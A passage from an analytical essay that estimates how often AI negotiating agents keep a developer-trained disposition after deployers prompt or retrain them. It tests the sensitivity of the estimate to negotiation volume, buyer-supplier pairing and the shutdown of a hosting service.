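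The 0.8 for prompted agents is especially uncertain. Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect in Project Deal, while a prompt for a disagreeable personality prevented almost every deal in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment. If the true figure were 0.2, the share of agents that keep the disposition would fall from 90.5% to 75.5%, even with few deployers retraining. Raising the 0.1 for retrained agents to 0.5 would add only two percentage points when few deployers retrain, but 16 points if 40% of negotiations involved retrained agents.

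These shares have to be measured in negotiations rather than deployers. If 990 small companies each negotiate 100 times a year and use their agents unchanged, while ten large ones each negotiate 100,000 times and retrain theirs, only 1% of deployers have retrained an agent, but those agents conduct 91% of the negotiations. With the same chances of survival as before, the disposition lasts in about 99% of companies on average but in only 18% of negotiations.

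Large companies are also the most likely to retrain, because they can spread the cost of training and Microsoft's hourly hosting charge over more negotiations. Even if a survey found that few companies fine-tune, suppliers who sell mostly to those few could still often face retrained models.

Retrained agents may also cluster on one side of negotiations, because large buyers tend to face many smaller suppliers. If 22% of buyers' agents and 90% of suppliers' agents keep the disposition, the average is still 56%, but both sides keep it in only 20% of negotiations, compared with 31% under random pairing. The share in which neither side keeps it falls from 19% to 8%. If the disposition is conciliatory, there would be fewer negotiations between two hard agents and more deals in which a hard buyer takes most of the surplus from a soft supplier.

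The closure of OpenAI's service could mean that more agents keep the disposition their developers trained. If many deployers retrain, and three quarters of them switch to prompts, the share of agents that keep the disposition rises from 56% to 77%. There is no such gain if they move to open-weight models and continue to retrain. Their agents would then start from whatever disposition the open model's developer gave it, and that developer may never have trained it for fairness.
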